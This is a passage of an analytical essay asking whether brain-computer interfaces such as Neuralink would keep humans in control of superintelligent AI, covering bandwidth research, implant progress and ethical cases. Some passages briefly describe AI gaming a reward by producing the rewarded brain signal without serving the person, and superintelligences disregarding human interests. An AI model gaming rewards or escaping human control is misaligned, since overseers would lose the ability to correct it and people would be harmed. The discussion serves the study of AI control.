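Russell argued in February 2026 that nobody should produce superintelligence before knowing how to control it (Synapse, *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it*). Musk's argument on the panel left out the possibility of waiting.

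### Chalmers on consciousness

Chalmers, as quoted in Big Think's *Automation Nightmare*, imagined a world populated by superhuman AIs without subjective experience. This danger is unrelated to control. Many people think nothing has meaning or value without experience. If they are right, this world would be worth nothing despite its intelligence. Chalmers called it a "zero" outcome and ranked it among the worst possible.

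He suggested that developers might therefore have reason to make AI human-like. Nobody has a complete theory of consciousness, but people know that humans are conscious, so the more an AI resembles a human, the more confident they can be that it is conscious. This conflicts somewhat with Russell's view, because an AI modelled closely on the brain may be among the hardest to understand. Such an AI might also be dangerous in the ways humans are, since being conscious doesn't stop people from becoming tyrants.

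Kurzweil made a similar-sounding but stronger claim on stage. 33rd Square quotes him as saying that human AI "is by definition at human levels, therefore is human", and that making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "human-level" describes what a system can do. Chalmers's example shows that a system could do everything a person can without having any conscious experience, and it could also have quite different values.

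Chalmers had written about merger in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He considered four possibilities for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, living alongside them as inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. They might do this by enhancing their brains or uploading their minds to computers. He thought that in the long run people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the machines' speed and capacity.

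If that is right, Musk's third layer, added to an otherwise unchanged brain, would be at most a temporary stage. People would then need to know whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person as before. Chalmers was fairly optimistic about both if the brain is replaced gradually while the person stays conscious, but he didn't claim to have settled either. A mistake could be disastrous without anyone noticing, because an unconscious copy would still say the procedure had gone well.

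### Tegmark, Selman and Tallinn

As moderator, Tegmark mostly asked questions, but he said that the time between human-level AI and superintelligence makes a huge difference. His book *Life 3.0*, published later that year, discusses merging with AI through both cyborgs and uploads. In it, he reported that most researchers expect the quickest route to superintelligence to bypass copying the brain, much as engineers built aeroplanes before they could build mechanical birds. This supports Harris's view of what will come first.

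Merged people appear in some of the futures Tegmark describes. In one, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully because they all respect property rights. Tegmark doubts this would last, since the superintelligences might see no reason to respect the property of much less intelligent humans. The presence of cyborgs in this future doesn't protect people who haven't merged.

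Selman's point about uneven progress suggests that linking people to AI would become less useful as AI gains the strengths it still lacks. His own work was on more conventional approaches to AI safety. Conn lists him among the researchers who spoke about verification and safe self-modification at the workshop before the main conference. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said the highlight of the event was the progress in AI safety research since the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting.

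The main written accounts of the discussion don't quote Tallinn, but his later actions show more of what he preferred. In March 2023 he, Russell, Selman and Tegmark signed a Future of Life Institute letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Musk also signed it, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

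## Would a brain link keep humans in control of AI?

Musk's plan for keeping humans in control depends on four claims: slow communication is what holds people back, engineers can build a faster link before superintelligence arrives, the joined system will do what the person wants, and wide access will stop anyone from dominating everyone else.

### Is bandwidth the limit?

Musk's figure of ten bits per second, which he gave in Dubai, is a good estimate. A bit is the information that settles one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in January 2025, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and found that people type, memorise numbers and play video games at about that rate.

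Typing is their simplest example. An expert types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's output is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which they can't predict.

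Blindfolded Rubik's Cube solving offers a way to test whether the fingers are the bottleneck, as Musk would argue. Solvers have to memorise the cube first, and this step can be timed. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 12 bits per second with hardly any need for fast movement. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says the fingers and larynx are "not a tight bottleneck".

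If that is right, an implant would also carry Musk's thoughts at about ten bits per second, and Zheng and Meister suggest he could use a telephone instead. They call the feeling of having far more in one's head than one can express "the Musk illusion". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering might not overcome this limit.

Some researchers have published replies arguing that the number is too low. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. The estimates differ largely because researchers count different things. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words. Even a rate four times as high wouldn't make Musk's argument work, since he wants people to communicate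 at something closer to computer speed.

Others say that ten bits per second measures the wrong thing. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks but thinks it would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives a rough calculation for posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and each can change ten times a second, describing the body takes about 465 bits per second. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to defend fast interfaces, but he agrees that people decide things slowly. He argues that a device may have to record a lot of data to extract a little, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read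 a short number plate.

This explains why Neuralink keeps adding electrodes, but it also shows why the electrode count is a misleading measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the mental states software can recognise in those signals, and what a person can confirm and wants to express. More electrodes help a lot with recording but much less with expression. In 2025 Paradromics reported that its implant had carried over 200 bits per second in sheep listening to musical tones. This was a good test of the hardware, but it didn't measure expression because the sheep were only listening.

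Jiang leaves open the possibility that Musk is right. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so there could be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that nobody has yet detected.

No interface that anyone is planning would let people keep pace with computers. If an implant made people communicate a thousand times faster, they would reach 10,000 bits per second. Computers, at Musk's figure of a trillion bits per second, would still be 100 million times faster. If people instead start from the 100 bits per second he gave in September 2026, computers would still be ten million times faster after the same improvement.

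A defender of Musk could reply that people don't need to keep pace with AI to stay in charge. A driver steers a car with a few bits per second, and a jury's verdict can be a single bit. The arithmetic seems right to me, since ten bits per second over an eight-hour day comes to 288,000 bits, enough to pick one plan from an enormous number. But knowing which plan to pick, when a much more intelligent system has written all of them, is a bigger obstacle than speed. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya concludes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," since bonobos already have much the same eyes, ears and hands as people.

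### Could the link arrive in time?

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, had allowed its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that companies use to support an application for approval. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies so far. The implant remains experimental, and the company hasn't said how long the new trial will last (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

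Neuralink is well behind its own schedule. The plans it showed investors called for implants in 38 people by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. It had reached 19 by the end of 2025, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run table. Its rivals are no further ahead in numbers. BCI Intel's *BCI implant count* (2026), an anonymous tally, put the worldwide total for research implants of this general kind at about 100 people in March.

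The devices do work. An able-bodied person using a mouse usually reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and Neuralink said that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 with his implant in 2024. Speech implants turn a paralysed person's attempts to talk into text. Zheng and Meister cite one that reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by their method, compared with 160 words a minute for comfortable speech. An implant that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

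Devices that need no surgery, such as *Brainfingers*, are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that users stayed below half a bit per second with the device, on tasks where the mouse gave about five or six. An implant's 8 bits per second is a huge improvement for someone who can't move, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get roughly what a mouse already provides.

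All of these devices read from the brain. Writing to it is harder, and a merger would need both. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) reported that Neuralink's vision implant, which would stimulate the brain directly, was only nearing human trials. Zheng and Meister were gloomy about earlier implants in the eye, whose users remained legally blind. A newer eye implant, PRIMA, has done better. In a trial published in October 2025, most patients who completed a year could read smaller letters than before.

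Letting someone see letters is still very far from giving them an idea or a skill. In Jiang's example, copying a pattern of brain activity from a pianist to another person wouldn't be enough to transfer the skill, because the pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas might be easier to write into the brain.

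AI has advanced much faster over the same period. In January 2024, the month of Arbaugh's surgery, DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a specialised program that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. In January 2026, when Neuralink had 21 participants, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a theorem-proving system called Aristotle solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with little human help. AI systems have solved much harder problems since then.

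The best hope for the link is that AI also speeds up brain research. Better software already extracts more information from the same electrodes, and a very capable AI might design an interface that no human engineer would think of. But the interface would still need years of trials. An AI capable of designing it might also already be the system people hoped to control, which is Harris's worry about the order of events.

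Some developers hope to avoid surgery and the delays that come with it. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that thought will be the main way people talk to their AIs within a couple of years. She had just joined Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the head into text. If she is right, the timing looks much better for fast communication, though not for the two-way merger that Musk and Kurzweil describe.

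### Would the joined system do what the person wants?

People who talk about merging with AI tend to run together three different things:

- **A faster channel.** The person and the AI exchange information quickly but remain separate, like a client with a direct line to a lawyer.
- **A shared goal.** The AI wants what the person wants. It could be loyal even if they communicated only by letter.
- **A single agent.** There is one set of goals and one process of deciding, as there normally is in a person whose brain has two halves.

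An implant supplies a faster channel. It doesn't make the AI loyal, any more than a better phone line makes a blackmailer loyal.

Musk needs a reason to think that a fast enough connection would turn two agents into one. His best evidence is probably the brain's two halves, which are connected by about 200 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, the two halves sometimes act at cross purposes, with one hand undoing what the other has just done. This suggests that connection does matter to the unity of a mind. But the two halves, like the limbic system and the cortex, grew up together, and a brain and a company's AI would not have. Nobody knows whether connecting a brain to an AI would produce one agent or two agents in very close contact. Neuralink's first implant had only about a thousand electrodes, so the experiment is a long way off.

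It also matters whether the person or the AI makes the decisions. Bashkansky describes a morning in 2027 when she wears a headband while reviewing an AI agent's work. A graph's labels confuse her and a paragraph annoys her. Conduit's model turns these vague reactions into written instructions and sends them automatically, and other AI agents carry them out. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and the AI decides by itself to update a chart she might want to show.

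The picture is attractive, as she intends, but the AI makes most of the decisions in it. She feels briefly annoyed, and the software works out what she would have asked for if she had thought about it. As long as it guesses well, she'll feel that everything is going according to her will. She would probably feel much the same if it guessed slightly wrong in a way that suited someone else.

*Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a system in which the user picks one of ten targets every four seconds. This conveys at most 0.83 bits per second, or about 100 bits in two minutes. An image generator can turn a rough shape specified this way into a detailed picture, but almost all the detail comes from the generator.

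Jiang's answer is that a decoded thought shouldn't count as the user's own until the user has chosen and confirmed it. A word may be active in the brain only because the person considered and rejected it. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that a speech implant can pick up words people say only in their heads. They also tested safeguards, including a decoder that stayed off until the user thought of a password phrase. Confirmation works well for sentences but less well for a plan that an AI has spent the equivalent of a year developing, because the user still has to understand the plan at human speed. The AI must either wait until the user understands it or go ahead with an approval that means very little.

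A brain link could also change what the person wants, as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease occasionally does. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient who could move well but became manic with his stimulator on, and was in his right mind but bedridden with it off. His doctors switched it off and asked which he preferred. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital, and they followed his choice. The doctors could ask him in a state they trusted, but a person who thinks with an AI all day may have no such state, or may find being disconnected so disabling that they would inevitably choose to reconnect.

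*Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*, a 2017 article in Nature by Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues, describes a milder, hypothetical case. A paralysed man is annoyed with the researchers testing his brain-controlled robotic arm, and the arm later crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for a malfunction but wonders whether his annoyance contributed to it. Neither he nor anyone else can easily tell, so it is unclear who was responsible.

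The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks a person might not survive a merger with AI. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she argues that anyone planning to merge needs to know what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers haven't settled. If it is the living brain, replacing the brain piece by piece ends the person at some point. If it is the pattern of someone's memories and ways of thinking, a drastic enhancement might change the pattern so much that a different person results. Nobody knows how much change is too much, and whoever woke up afterward would feel fine whether or not the original person had survived.

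Musk could reply that his third layer adds to the brain without replacing any of it. That answers Schneider fairly well while the layer is small, but much less well once the layer does most of the thinking.

Interfaces could also help with control in a more modest way. Developers train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, which are slow to collect and leave out a lot. Brain signals could add information about what people want but don't think to mention. In 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University had volunteers watch a robot sort objects into two bins. When the robot chose wrongly, caps on the volunteers' heads picked up a signal the brain produces when it notices a mistake. The robot could use this signal to correct itself without anyone pressing a button or speaking.

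I expect data like this to be useful, and a group of volunteers could provide it without the whole population merging with AI. But the method has two weaknesses. A brain can't produce an error signal for a mistake it hasn't noticed, so the method fails in the very cases where a superintelligence would be most dangerous. And an AI rewarded for producing a certain brain signal might learn to produce it without doing what the person wants, as the boat-racing system learned to collect points without racing, and a direct link into the brain would make that easier.

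### Would wide access keep power even?

Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that a Neuralink implant costs about $40,000 including surgery. Musk hopes to lower that to $1,000 to $2,000, with a ten-minute operation. If he succeeds, many people could afford one, but supply would still limit how many could get one for a long time. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, interprets Musk's promise of "high-volume" production as hundreds of implants a year, moving toward low thousands, and eventually perhaps tens of thousands. At 50,000 a year, it would take 20 years to reach a million people, about one in 8,000 of those alive now.

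Wearable devices would spread much faster, so this objection is temporary. But owning a device is only a small part of having power, because the AI runs in a company's data centre and the user rents it. Two people with identical implants would not be equals if one could pay for a thousand AI agents and the other for only one. Musk's condition would also have to cover computing power, which is expensive and belongs to a few companies.

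Users also depend on whoever writes the software. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, most of the threads in his brain slipped out of place and he lost much of his control over the cursor. Neuralink's engineers restored it by changing how the software read the remaining signals, but he depended on their being able and willing to do so. Zheng and Meister mention patients left with abandoned implants in their eyes after the manufacturers closed. For someone who relies on an AI to think, a change of terms or a forced update could be considerably worse than losing control of a cursor, and a government could demand either.

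Even if everyone had equal access to AI, some people would misuse it. If a billion people each had a very capable AI that obeyed them, and only one in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, that would still be a thousand people. Musk's hope that many users will keep each other in check is reasonable for threats like a would-be dictator, who has to overpower many equally well-equipped opponents. It is much less reasonable for threats like an engineered virus, because everyone else has to be protected all the time against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Developers could limit what the AI will do for its owner, but then it would no longer simply follow its owner's will, and the people who set the limits would hold much of the power that Musk wanted to spread around.

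### Altman's version

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published a blog post called *The Merge* in December 2017. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and it would be better for people and AI to be on the same team. His idea of a merger was looser than Musk's and could involve either electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

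He also thought it had already begun, since people take instructions from their phones and social media feeds determine how they feel. This is an odd example to find encouraging, because the companies behind the feeds choose what to show people largely to sell advertising. The feeds influence people on the companies' behalf, and being close to a machine in this sense doesn't mean a person shares its owner's interests.

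Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to build the more literal kind of link. The research company announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors and no product. It aims to communicate with neurons through specially designed molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for an interface that also uses ultrasound to read the brain without surgery.

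Ultrasound can cover far more of the brain than a few threads. But researchers who use it to read brain activity usually track blood flow, which lags behind the neurons' activity by a second or more, so it isn't an obvious way to get the bandwidth Musk wants. Merge Labs hopes its molecules will provide a more direct signal.

OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and said it would work with the company on AI models for the interface. If the plan succeeds, OpenAI could supply the AI, own part of the company that makes the link to it, and help write the software that interprets the user's intentions.
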